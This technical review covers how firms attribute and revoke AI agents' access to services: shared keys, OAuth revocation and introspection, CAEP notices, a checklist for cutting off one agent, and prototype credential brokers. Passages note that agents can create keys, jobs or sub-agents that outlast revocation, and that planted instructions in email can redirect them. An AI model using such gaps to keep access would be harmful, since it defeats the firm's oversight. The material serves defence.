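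This arrangement requires that only the gateway have the key. If an old copy remains on Ana's laptop, an agent there could use it to bypass the gateway. The request would then appear in the service's log but not in the gateway's. Regularly comparing the two logs would therefore help the firm find leaked keys and faults in the gateway.

MCP gateways have become easier to build. They can now route traffic by the "Mcp-Method" header instead of inspecting the contents of each request, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. A gateway may still need the tool's name and inputs to enforce a rule that allows reading but not deletion. Some gateways can also use the identity assertion grant. With this grant, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the firm's identity provider can apply administrator approval and map scopes before an agent gets access to another company's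 service.

The rules for gateway behaviour and logging are less settled. Dumbris (2026), in *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps*, reports that an earlier roadmap listed audit trails and gateway behaviour as unfinished, and that MCP's developers planned to handle them through extensions instead of the core protocol. Firms may therefore have to agree on log fields with each supplier.

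The outside service also can't verify a gateway's log, because the firm keeps it. If the two companies disagree about a deletion, the service can show that the request used the firm's key, but it has to trust the firm about whether Omar or Mei was behind it. The firm could give the service more evidence by keeping the expired, signed delegation token with each log entry. The service could then check that the firm's authorization server had named Omar and the support agent, though the firm controls that server too.

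## How access is revoked, and how long it takes

Once the firm has identified the support agent and Omar from a log, it knows whose access to revoke. The type of credential largely determines who else loses access and how long the agent can keep working. The revocation delay is the time between the decision to revoke access and the last request the service still accepts.

### Replacing a shared key

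Revocation is hardest when the whole example firm shares one API key. Revoking that key stops all 13 agents and the four employees' own use of the service, so a problem with one holder means all 17 legitimate holders need a new key. Dodds (2026), in *How to revoke AI agent access in one place*, points out that people therefore hesitate to revoke shared keys during an incident, when they most need to act. He writes for Kody, a product that holds credentials for agents.

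If the firm knows which agent is at fault, it can end that agent's process without revoking the key. That may be enough for a faulty program, but a thief who has copied the key can still use it.

When nobody is misusing the key, the firm can replace it without interrupting anyone's work. Ilac, in *How to Rotate Access Keys for IAM Users*, gives this sequence for AWS keys:

1. Create a second key while the first still works.
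2. Give the new key to every program and check that each one works.
3. Deactivate the old key.
4. Check the programs again.
5. Delete the old key.

An administrator deactivates the key before deleting it because deactivation is reversible. AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* states that nobody can recover a deleted key. If Mei's spreadsheet agent fails at step 4, the firm can reactivate the old key while someone fixes the agent.

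At step 2, the firm should give each holder a separate key, or it will have the same problem next time. AWS allows only two keys per user, so separate keys there require separate users. A user who already has two keys can't be given a replacement until someone deletes one.

#### Finding every copy

The second step assumes that the firm knows every program that uses the key. *Managing API Keys for AI Agents* (Davies, 2026) lists places where agents leave keys, including configuration files, prompt logs and automatically generated code repositories. Davies works for Zuplo, which sells software for managing API keys.

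AWS shows when each key was last used. Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v3.0.0 L1*, an older edition of a widely used security checklist, suggests waiting several days and checking the old key for any use before going further. But if Ben has a script that exports invoices on the first of each month, and the firm watches the key from the 3rd to the 8th, the key will look unused. The firm will learn about the script when the export fails the following month. If the key was used recently, someone still has to work out which program used it.

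Davies describes an overlap of 24 to 72 hours between the old and new keys as typical for routine replacements, and 7 to 14 days for scheduled replacements in larger operations. An agent making 300 calls a minute could make 432,000 calls in 24 hours, so an overlap is a bad idea if someone has stolen the key. AWS advises customers to deactivate a key immediately if they suspect a compromise, and Davies recommends deleting it with no transition. The firm then has to revoke the key before replacing it, so all 17 holders wait for new keys.

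A newer edition of the checklist, in Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less*, calls for replacing keys at least every 90 days. This limits how long a thief can use a key that nobody knows is stolen, although 90 days is still a long time. According to Ilac, regular replacement also tests the procedure before the firm needs it in a hurry.

### What a firm can revoke separately

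A grant is the permission under which an agent gets tokens to act for a user. With separate identities and grants, the firm can revoke access in several ways.

| What the firm revokes | What it needs | Sources cut off, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One task | A separate grant for the task | 0 |
| Omar's grant to the support agent | Credentials specific to Omar and the agent | 1 |
| The support agent, for all users | A separate identity for the agent | 4 |
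| Omar's grants to all agents | A list of all his grants | 4 |
| The key everyone shares | Nothing more | 20 |

Revoking one task does not cut off any of the 20 sources, because the support agent can still do other work for Omar. Revoking his grants to all agents stops his three personal agents and prevents the support agent from acting for him, but he can still use the service himself. If he leaves the firm, an administrator must also disable his account.

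Separating tasks takes the most work. Omar might ask the agent for a report and then a bulk correction of addresses. If both tasks use the same grant, the firm can't revoke the correction's access without affecting the report. Giving each task its own token isn't enough if the agent can use the grant to get another token. A separate grant per task solves this, but users may have to approve more requests, and someone has to record which grant belongs to which task. This is probably worthwhile for a long job that can delete records, but not for looking up a phone number.

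To stop an agent, the firm has to revoke the agent's current tokens and prevent it from getting more. If the firm revokes only the token that the support agent got for Omar, the agent can repeat the token exchange and get another one seconds later. To withdraw Omar's grant, the firm must also have the authorization server refuse to issue this agent new tokens for Omar.

### Refresh tokens and the revocation endpoint

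Many agents can renew their access with a refresh token. Ana's mail agent might have an access token that lasts 15 minutes and a refresh token that lasts for months. Revoking only the access token may just make the agent request another.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to revoke either kind of token. The agent's software sends the token to a revocation address on the authorization server. The server authenticates the software, checks that it issued the token to that software, and invalidates the token. Every implementation must support revoking refresh tokens and should support revoking access tokens.

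When a server that can revoke access tokens revokes a refresh token, it should also invalidate all access tokens from the same grant. It doesn't have to revoke the refresh token when it revokes an access token, so the refresh token may keep working. If the firm can revoke only one, it should normally choose the refresh token.

Under RFC 7009, "OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation", only the software that holds a token can ask the server to revoke it, because the standard is mainly for cleaning up when a user logs out or uninstalls an application. This limits its use in an emergency. An administrator can't count on a misbehaving agent's software to send the request, so they need a control on the authorization server itself, which the standard permits but doesn't define.

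The server also returns the success code 200 whether it revokes a token or receives one that is already invalid. A script that sends a mistyped token could therefore report success while the real one keeps working. The firm should check that the service now refuses the real token.

A service may keep accepting an access token after it has been revoked. Many access tokens are self-contained, like the signed delegation tokens, so the service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. A revoked token of this kind passes those checks until it expires.

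### Checking a token's status

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines a way for a service to check a token with the authorization server. The service sends the token, and the server replies with an "active" field set to true or false. "True" generally means that the server issued the token, nobody has revoked it, and it is within its validity period. The reply can also include the user, the client ID and the scope.

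For a revoked token, the reply should contain only "active": false, without a reason. The service's log may therefore not show whether a request failed because the token was revoked or because it expired. The investigator will also need the authorization server's log.

A service can cache the result of a token check and reuse it for a while instead of checking every time. Richer warns that if someone revokes the token in the meantime, the service will keep accepting it until the cached result expires.

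### How many calls get through

The number of calls a service accepts after revocation is the agent's call rate multiplied by the delay. Davies says an agent can call one address hundreds of times a minute, so 300 calls a minute is a reasonable figure for a busy agent.

If the service checks only whether a token has expired, it can accept a 15-minute token for up to 15 minutes after the firm revokes it. At 300 calls a minute, that allows up to 4,500 calls. If revocation happens at a random point in the token's life, 7.5 minutes remain on average, which allows 2,250 calls. If the service also checks the token's status and caches the result for 60 seconds, it accepts at most 300 calls after revocation.

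| What the service checks | Longest delay | Most calls accepted | Average calls accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| Expiry of a 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| Expiry of a 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 1,500 | 750 |
| Status, cached for 60 seconds | 1 minute | 300 | 150 |
| Status, on every call | Almost none | Very few | Very few |

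These figures assume that the agent can't get a new token after access is revoked and that it uses each token until it expires. Many programs renew early. If the agent replaces each 15-minute token after ten minutes, the one it is using always has between five and 15 minutes left. The average delay is then ten minutes, or 3,000 calls.

The table also assumes that revocations spread instantly. Zuplo's system checks API keys in more than 300 data centres and by default caches each valid key for 60 seconds. According to Davies, revocations reach every data centre within seconds, but a cached key keeps working there until its entry expires. If a revocation took five seconds to reach a data centre that had renewed its entry just before it arrived, the key would work there for 65 seconds after being revoked, which allows 325 calls.

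People can easily add more delay than the software does. Dodds describes a team searching for one agent's access across GitHub, Stripe, Sentry and Slack, each with its own settings page. If an administrator takes ten minutes to find the right credential, the agent can make 3,000 calls in that time. A firm without a list of its agents' credentials would probably benefit more from making one than from reducing a token's lifetime from 15 minutes to five.

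### The cost of checking every call

Checking status on every call adds load and delay. An agent that makes 300 calls a minute would cause 300 status checks a minute, compared with about one if a single server caches the result for 60 seconds. If all 13 of the firm's agents worked at that rate, the authorization server would handle 3,900 checks a minute instead of about 13. At 20 milliseconds per check, an agent that makes 1,000 calls one after another would wait an extra 20 seconds.

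The authorization server may also go down. If a service then rejects every request it can't check, all the firm's agents will stop, including the ones that work properly. If it accepts those requests, a revoked token will work again during the outage. A 60-second cache can keep agents running through a brief outage, but not a long one.

Short-lived tokens also require the authorization server, but less often. If the server fails, agents with five-minute tokens can keep working for up to five minutes but can't renew their tokens. Each agent needs only one new token every five minutes, instead of 1,500 status checks.

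The service could use cached answers when an agent reads a record and make a fresh check before the agent deletes one. If one call in 100 is a deletion, that adds three checks a minute. During an outage, the service could still allow reads but refuse deletions. Richer recommends choosing the cache time based on how sensitive the service is and how likely revocation is. For the customer-records service, treating reads and deletions differently seems better than either checking every call or relying on expiry alone.

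### Notifying other services

With the identity assertion grant, the other company's authorization server issues Ana's access token. If the firm later disables her account at its own identity provider, a status check with the other company's server may still show the token as active.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) describes this as a general gap in systems that rely on another organisation's login. Sessions often last for days or weeks, and services had no standard way to receive security updates during that time. In September 2025 the Foundation announced final versions of standards meant to close the gap. The two most relevant to revocation are the Shared Signals Framework, which governs how systems exchange notices, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines notices about changes to access. The Foundation lists Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters.

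The firm's identity provider would act as the transmitter and the customer-records service as the receiver. They set up an event stream, which specifies the kinds of notices the service will receive and about whom. When an administrator ends Omar's session, the identity provider sends the service a signed notice, and the service can then end its own session for him without having to check with the identity provider on every call.

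*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines several kinds of notice. "Session revoked" reports that a session has ended, and "credential change" reports that someone created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. "Token claims change" reports a new value for a field in a token, such as the user's role. A firm could use this last notice to reduce an agent's permissions without stopping it entirely.

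#### Naming one agent and one user

The framework covers programs as well as people. Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2024), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, a draft of the framework, include "human or robotic principals" among the subjects of a notice. A notice can identify its subject by several details at once, and CAEP applies a session revocation to any session that matches all of them. One example in CAEP combines a user, a device and a customer organisation. To end only the sessions in which the support agent acts for Omar, the firm might combine a user and an application:

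```json
"sub_id": {
  "format": "complex",
  "user": {
    "format": "email",
    "email": "omar@firm.example"
  },
  "application": {
    "format": "opaque",
    "id": "support-agent"
  }
}
```

The service has to understand both the user and the application named in the notice. If it reads the user but ignores the application, it may end all of Omar's sessions. The 2024 draft lets the identity provider mark a part of the notice as critical, and a service that can't process that part must discard the notice. This protects Omar's other sessions but leaves the support agent's access in place. The two companies should test this before they depend on it.

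CAEP's list of credential types includes passwords, certificates and security keys, but not API keys, although two companies can agree to add another type. If the support agent uses a static API key, a notice that ends Omar's session may not affect the key.

A notice can also arrive late. In one sample in CAEP, the identity provider issues the notice 168 seconds after the session ended. The times are invented, but an agent making five calls a second could make 840 in such a gap. The stream may also not cover the agent. Under the 2024 draft, a transmitter can start a stream with no subjects, and the receiver then gets notices only about subjects it adds. The firm could use the draft's test notices to confirm that the stream works.

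The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for session revocation, credential changes and changes in whether a device meets company rules. It doesn't require products to support all three, so the firm should ask whether a product handles session revocation before buying it.

### Access that outlasts revocation

Revoking every token doesn't necessarily stop everything an agent started.

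#### Open connections

Some services check an agent's token only when the agent opens a connection, so an agent subscribed to a live feed of customer changes might keep receiving it after the token expires. Similarly, an open VPN tunnel can stay open after the user's account is disabled. The service or gateway therefore has to close existing connections, including long downloads, as well as refuse new ones.

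#### Queued jobs

If the support agent has already asked the records service to delete 10,000 old records overnight, the service may run the job under its own authority without checking the agent's token again.

Checking access again when the job runs is safer, but how well this works depends on whose access the service checks. According to Dodds, Kody runs scheduled jobs as the person who turned them on and checks that person's current access. This works well when a person leaves. But if Ana's agent created a job that runs as Ana, revoking the agent's connection may not stop the job, because Ana still has access. Someone has to find and cancel such jobs.

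#### Sub-agents

RFC 7009 links tokens that come from the same grant, but a sub-agent may have its own token from a different grant. To revoke the agents' tokens together, the authorization server would then need its own record of which agent passed authority to which. Without that record, the firm must find each sub-agent in the logs, and in a large graph of agents it could easily miss a branch.

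#### Credentials the agent created

An agent with broad permissions can create an API key, a user account, a public link to a file or a rule that forwards email. Each may keep working after the firm revokes the agent's own credentials. AWS advises customers whose key has been compromised to deactivate it and to look for unauthorised users, roles and policies. Even without an attacker, a coding agent that needs database access for a test might create an account and never remove it.

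The agent may also have read credentials that belong to others. If Ana's code agent could read a file containing her mail agent's key, the firm should replace that key too.

### What revocation can't undo

Revocation stops future requests, but it doesn't restore a deleted record, recall an email or retrieve a customer list that someone has already downloaded. If the 4,500 calls that a late revocation lets through are all deletions, the firm could lose 4,500 records and will need backups to restore them. Reversing some actions, such as a payment to another company, may require that company's cooperation.

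Limits on what an agent can do also reduce the damage possible before its access is revoked. If the service allowed the support agent only 20 deletions an hour, the agent could delete at most 20 records during a 15-minute delay, provided the hourly limit did not reset in that time.

### Cutting off one agent

The firm could take the following steps to stop the support agent for all four users without affecting the other agents, and to keep the evidence of what the support agent did. To stop it only for Omar, the firm would apply the first three steps to the combination of Omar and that agent.

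1. **Block its requests.** If the firm has an API gateway, it should reject the agent's identity there, which can take effect on the next request. Otherwise, it should deactivate the agent's own key at the service. Someone should write down the exact time.
2. **Stop new credentials.** The firm disables the agent's account on the authorization server and its registration in SPIRE. It shouldn't delete either yet, because investigators may need them to match IDs in the logs to the agent.
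3. **Revoke existing credentials.** The administrator revokes the agent's refresh tokens first, then any access tokens the server can revoke. If outside services accept CAEP notices, the firm sends them one.
4. **Isolate the program.** The firm closes the agent's open connections and takes its server off the network, if nothing else depends on that server. It should avoid restarting the machine or wiping it, since the agent's recent conversations may exist only in memory. For a personal agent on a laptop, suspending the process is less disruptive.
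5. **Copy the logs.** The firm saves records from the service, the gateway, the authorization server and the agent's harness somewhere the agent can't change them. The harness's record of prompts and tool calls may show whether someone planted an instruction.
6. **Look for remaining access.** Using the copied logs, someone searches for queued jobs, sub-agents, and any keys, accounts or forwarding rules the agent created. The firm saves the details of each before disabling it. If a job is due to run soon, this step should come before copying the logs.
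7. **Test the result.** An administrator sends a harmless read request with each old credential and confirms that the service refuses it. Someone also checks that the other 12 agents still work, then watches the logs for at least the lifetime of the longest-lived access token.
8. **Repair the damage.** The firm uses the logs to restore deleted records, correct changed ones and tell anyone whose data the agent exposed.
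9. **Delete the old credentials.** This waits until the investigation is over. If the firm wants to use the agent again, it should issue new credentials with only the permissions the agent needs.

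## What tests of prototype systems show

To stop one agent cleanly, a firm needs credentials that the agent can't copy and a rule for which other agents lose access with it. The prototypes MiniScope and SUDP are credential brokers, so the agent never holds the service's real credential. VERA, also a prototype, works out which agents should lose access when someone withdraws a delegation.

### MiniScope: permissions for a session

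Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses. If Ana asks her mail agent to answer a message, it works roughly like this:

1. The agent plans its tool calls and sends the plan to MiniScope.
2. MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan and asks Ana to approve any she hasn't already granted. She can allow them once, for this session or always, or refuse.
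3. The agent receives a session token and attaches it to each call.
4. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes. If the call is allowed, MiniScope attaches Ana's real credential and forwards it to the mail service.

When the session ends, MiniScope discards the permissions that Ana granted only for that session.

Overlapping scopes complicate finding the smallest set. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way. MiniScope gives each scope a weight based on how many operations it permits, then solves an optimisation problem to cover every planned call with the lowest total weight.

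#### The tests

A language model wrote about 2,600 test requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues asked five models to choose the scopes. The proprietary models found an optimal set 70–83% of the time, and the open-source models did so 20–34% of the time.

"Optimal" here means optimal by MiniScope's own measure. Suppose either of two scopes would cover the plan, but one permits ten kinds of reading and the other permits one kind of reading and one kind of deletion. Counting operations favours the one that permits deletion. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether the best set is unique.

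The agent's plan may also require more access than necessary. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that could write a report from approved records on its own machine but plans to send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. MiniScope could find the smallest set of permissions for that plan without detecting that a better plan exists.

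The extra delay was small. These are the average times per request, in seconds:

| Task | No permission checks | MiniScope | A model chooses the scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation in one application | 2.92 | 3.04 | 6.49 |
| Several operations in one application | 4.42 | 4.54 | 10.20 |
| Several operations across applications | 4.91 | 5.23 | 20.50 |

MiniScope added about 3–7% to the time taken in these three settings, slightly more than the 1–6% reported in the paper's abstract. These times don't include how long the user takes to answer a prompt.

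To estimate how often users would see a prompt, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and several types of user. They report that 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the user. A model playing a security-conscious user had to confirm requests a quarter as often as it did when each operation needed separate permission. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show whether Ana would read the prompts or just click "allow".

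The same method found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although the connector was advertised only for reading them.

These tests cover permissions, delay and prompts, but not attribution or how long revocation takes. As with an API gateway, the firm would need MiniScope's own records to identify the agent.

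### SUDP: approval for one described operation

If Ana has given her mail agent session-long permission to delete messages, MiniScope won't stop a malicious email from causing the agent to delete the wrong message. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each approval to a particular operation instead. A program called a custodian stores the service's encrypted credential.

Suppose Omar asks the support agent to delete a duplicate customer record:

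1. The agent makes its usual call, with a harmless reference in place of the API key.
2. Software outside the agent's control turns the call into a description in a fixed format. It includes the credential to use, the method, a hash of the request body, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. The custodian adds a random value that works only once.
3. Omar's device shows him the description. If he approves, his passkey, a private key held by the device, signs a hash of the description and the random value. The passkey also produces a key that can unlock the stored API key.
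4. The custodian recomputes the hash from the description it received and checks Omar's signature. It rejects the request if anything in the description has changed.
5. The custodian unlocks the API key, makes the call and returns only the result to the agent.

With *o* for the description, *r* for the random value and H for the hash function, Omar's passkey signs:

`β = H(label || r || H(o))`

The `||` sign means joining values together, and the label keeps this signature from being confused with one made for another purpose.

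This is better evidence of intent than a DPoP signature, which doesn't cover the request body. If the custodian keeps the description and signature, the firm can show that Omar's passkey approved this deletion. But the standard fields in the description don't include the agent that proposed the deletion, so the custodian would have to log the agent separately.

#### A speed test and a proof

Yu and colleagues timed 100 calls with all the software on one machine. A direct call took 0.45 milliseconds on average, and a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds. The test used software in place of a passkey, and nobody had to read or approve anything.

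For 300 calls, the extra computing time would be about 0.23 seconds. If Omar spent five seconds approving each call, he would need 25 minutes. SUDP therefore also allows standing grants, which cover repeated use until they expire. These take about 0.52 milliseconds per call, but Omar no longer sees each operation before it happens.

The paper also offers a proof that SUDP has six of seven security properties, including that a compromised agent can't obtain the credential. Protecting the credential from someone who can read the custodian's memory requires special hardware. The proof assumes that the description contains every detail that affects what the call is allowed to do, and that Omar's device displays it accurately. If the description of an email left out the bcc field, Omar could approve the email without knowing a stranger would get a copy.

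The reported measurements cover speed, not whether agents finish their tasks or how well users spot a bad request.

### VERA: withdrawing one delegation

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) addresses what should happen to other agents when someone withdraws a delegation. It represents delegations as a graph in which each link is a signed grant from one party to another. An agent stays active as long as at least one path of valid links connects it to a root, a party the system trusts from the start.

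When someone withdraws a link, VERA works out whom to revoke in four steps:

1. List everyone reachable from a root.
2. Remove the withdrawn link.
3. List everyone who is still reachable.
4. Revoke those who appear only in the earlier list.

When a link *e* is withdrawn from the graph G, the agents to revoke are those that can be reached in G but not in G without *e*, written `reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})`.

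#### Two users and one shared agent

Suppose Mei and Omar are both roots. Each has delegated to the support agent, which has delegated to a report agent:

```text
Mei  ---+
        +--> support agent --> report agent
Omar ---+
```

Omar now withdraws his delegation. Both agents are still reachable through Mei, so VERA revokes neither. This is the intended result, because Mei still needs them.

But VERA's rule establishes only that the support agent is active, so it doesn't ensure that the agent now acts only for Mei. If the customer-records service checks nothing else, the agent can go on reading records for Omar. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule.

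The firm could get the right result by keeping a separate graph for each user:

| Delegations in the graph | Active before Omar withdraws | Active afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mei's and Omar's | Support agent, report agent | Support agent, report agent |
| Mei's only | Support agent, report agent | Support agent, report agent |
| Omar's only | Support agent, report agent | Neither |

The service would also have to identify which graph applies to a request. It could do this with a delegation token that names Omar or Mei as well as the agent. The service would then refuse the support agent's requests for Omar and accept its requests for Mei.

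Simultaneous withdrawals also have to be checked together. If Mei and Omar both withdraw, neither agent has a path left, so both should lose access. A program that checked each withdrawal separately against the original graph would revoke neither agent's access, because each time it would find the other user's path intact. In tests on 200 random graphs, checking withdrawals separately and combining the results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

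#### Results and overhead

The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, then simulated 1,960 withdrawals to compare VERA with simpler rules. One rule revokes the agent at the end of the withdrawn link and every agent below it. It gave the intended result in 35.7% of cases, and cut off the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where another path to it remained. Another rule follows links only within one organisation. It gave the intended result in 49% of cases, and failed to revoke some agents in all 880 cases where revocation should have reached another organisation.

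VERA gave the right answer in all 500 runs, which were repeats of 25 cases. The test defined the right answer by VERA's own rule, so the result shows that the software applies the rule correctly, not that the rule matches what users want. In more independent checks, the software rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 attempts to hide a remaining link.

Agents with more than one parent may be fairly common. Of 47 graphs extracted from the code of 28 third-party LangGraph applications, 31 contained such an agent. The graphs show how the programs pass work around, but not which permissions anyone granted.

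For a graph of 2,000 nodes, finding the agents to revoke took about 2 milliseconds and verifying the signed proof took 464. A service would do this when it receives a revocation, not on every call. The tests did not measure how long a revocation takes to reach the service.

### Other prototypes

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on controlling what agents can do. One system it covers, IsolateGPT, keeps an agent's applications apart and added less than 30% overhead on most tested queries. Another, the Open Agent Passport, checks a policy before each tool call. Under a strict policy, it reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, provided nobody had compromised the checking software. Both results are about preventing harm and don't show whether the log would have recorded the right agent.

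PORTICO, also in that review, issues permissions for a subtask and revokes them when the subtask ends. With it, the firm could stop Omar's bulk address correction without stopping his report. An agent can pass the check on every call and still keep permissions it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) proposes ways to measure this leftover authority.

Some work offers only a design or a formal result. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) sets out a payment protocol and illustrates it with scenarios. Bounded Agents, a system that tracks shared budgets and past actions, has a formal result about combining agents safely. According to Zhou and Zhang, that result assumes the system decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise, the system could approve purchases by two agents at once when their shared budget covers only one.

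### Comparing keys and tokens on the same tasks

The papers on MiniScope, SUDP and VERA don't compare shared keys, separate keys and delegation tokens on the same tasks. Yu and colleagues come closest. They rate SUDP and ten alternatives, including ordinary bearer tokens and several delegation schemes, but they based the ratings on public documentation, not side-by-side tests. Rashidi found a similar gap in the work on coding agents, where researchers have almost never compared isolation and permission systems on a shared benchmark.

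The claim that replacing a shared key with a delegation token cuts the possible sources of an action from 20 to one is based on what each credential contains, not on a controlled experiment. This reasoning holds if the services log what they receive and nobody copies a credential. An experiment could measure how often both conditions are met.

The example firm would make a reasonable test case. Researchers could send the same requests from all 20 sources under each arrangement, then give investigators only the logs and count how often they name the right user and agent. The researchers could also revoke one agent's access, time its last accepted request and count how many other agents stop working. Some trials should include a copied key, because otherwise separate keys would look as reliable as credentials that are much harder to copy.

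*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed criteria for judging such systems. It recommends measuring attacks prevented, requests wrongly refused, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing identity systems and whether audit records survive. If attacks prevented were the only measure, a system that stopped every attack by refusing half of Ana's legitimate requests would score well.

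Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may finish its task without using its excess permissions, so a test should record what the agent could have done as well as what it did. They also recommend introducing timeouts and permission changes during a task. Suppose the support agent orders a replacement part, the request times out, and the firm revokes the agent's access. Revocation prevents a second attempt, but someone still has to ask the supplier whether the original order went through.

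## What scans, surveys and official guidance show

Most firms connect agents to services with software that someone else wrote, rather than with prototypes, and much of that software is public. Two security companies have searched public code on GitHub to find out which credentials this software uses and how often they leak.

### Which credentials MCP servers ask for

An MCP server usually needs its own credential for the service behind it. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) found that 53% of servers rely on static credentials and only 8.5% use OAuth. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells short-lived credentials for agents, so the result suits its business, but the post explains the method in enough detail for readers to judge it.

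GitHub's search tool returns at most 1,000 results per query, so Astrix ran many narrow queries, such as searches for code in a particular programming language or for the name of a settings file that Claude's desktop app uses. It sorted the results by stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Astrix collected 5,205 projects this way. It then used a language model to determine from each project's README, the page that introduces it, whether the project was a real MCP server, what credentials it needed and how a user would supply them.

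About 30% of the projects weren't real servers, so the percentages seem to describe about 3,600 servers, not the 5,200 in the post's title.

| What the README mentions | Share of all servers | Share of servers that mention credentials |
|---|---|---|
| API keys or access tokens | 53% | 60% |
| OAuth | 8.5% | 10% |
| Credentials of an unknown type | 26.4% | 30% |
| No credentials | 12% | |

If all the servers in the "unknown" row used static credentials, the static share would be 79%. If they all used OAuth, the OAuth share would be 35%, still well below the 53% for static credentials. So static credentials are more common than OAuth either way, as long as the model classified the other servers correctly. Skverer acknowledges that it probably misclassified some servers, including some that mention credentials without needing any.

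The "static" category is also slightly too broad, because it includes access tokens as well as API keys, and some access tokens expire. A README that has instructions to paste in a token may not include how long the token lasts.

Sorting by stars affects the sample too. Skverer argues that the results should be close to the truth because popular projects are more likely to be genuine and the sample covers about 19% of MCP servers on GitHub. The 19% depends on a rough estimate of 20,000 servers, and a large sample can still be unrepresentative. The sample also gives a server with ten users the same weight as one with 10,000, and it leaves out servers that companies host without publishing their code. MCP's rules point hosted servers towards OAuth, so static credentials may be less common among the servers people use than among those on GitHub.

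The study also found that 79% of the servers that use API keys read them from environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). This is less worrying than it sounds, because MCP's rules for local servers recommend the practice. Astrix released a free tool with the study that fetches a key from a secure store and then puts it in an environment variable. A firm that used the tool would keep the key out of its configuration files, which is an improvement, but its server would still count towards the 79%.

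The developers of these servers often have no better option than to ask for an API key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many of the services people want to connect don't support OAuth. The 53% therefore partly reflects what those services accept.

It doesn't measure key sharing, because a README with instructions for creating a key doesn't show whether Ana will create one for each agent or give the same key to all three.

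### Which keys leak

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts secrets that people published by mistake in public GitHub commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. The company, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. These included 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files.

Some of its detectors look for a fixed pattern, such as the prefix a provider adds to every key. Others use machine learning to predict from context whether an unstructured string is a password or key. For detectors prone to false alarms, the company counts a secret only if it was valid when it first appeared. It excludes projects with abnormally high leak rates, and it reprocessed its data back to 2021 so that a better filter wouldn't distort the trend.

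Of the 24,008 MCP secrets, 2,117 (8.8%) still worked when GitGuardian detected them. That is a minimum, because the company can't test every provider's keys, so the other 91% may include working keys as well as keys that their owners had already revoked. The count doesn't give a leak rate, because it leaves out configuration files that contained no secrets.

The damage a thief could do with these keys varies widely by type. GitGuardian lists Google API keys as the most common working type, at 19.2%, followed by connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, at 14%. Keys for three web search and retrieval services make up another 34%. A stolen search key mostly lets the thief run up a bill. A connection string can contain a database's user name and password, and whoever uses it will appear in the database's log as the legitimate account.

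These leaks also undermine the plan of giving each agent its own key, because anyone could have made a request logged under a published key.

Setup instructions seem to be one cause. According to GitGuardian, the instructions for popular MCP servers tell users to put keys directly into a configuration file, which people then commit with the rest of the project.

The same report's much larger count of 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services is less relevant to agents than it appears, because many of those secrets are keys for calling a model or a related service. An ordinary chatbot needs such a key too, and the key gives no access to the firm's customer records.

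According to the report, 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of commits overall. For much of the year, though, the Claude Code commits were about twice as long, so their leak rate per line of code may have been similar. GitGuardian found that by December their leak rate had fallen to that of human authors.

### Leaked keys that nobody revokes

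The most useful figure for revocation comes from January 2026, when GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked. A heading in its report wrongly gives this as 64% of the secrets "leaked in 2022". The figure excludes secrets that didn't work when the company first tested them.

GitGuardian gives the same figure for later years.

| Year of the leak | Still working | Replaced or revoked |
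|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% | 36% |
| 2023 | 66% | 34% |
| 2024 | 70% | 30% |
| 2025 | 77% | 23% |

If each year's leaks follow the same course, most owners who act do so early. About 23% of the working keys stop working within about a year, and that share rises by only another 13 percentage points over the next three years.

GitGuardian's explanation is that teams can't replace keys without risking an outage. That is consistent with how hard it is to replace a shared key when nobody knows which programs use it. But the retest shows only that the keys still work, and there are more ordinary explanations. Some keys may belong to abandoned projects or empty test accounts, and some owners may not have read the warning. GitGuardian emails the author of a commit when it finds a secret, and it sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025.

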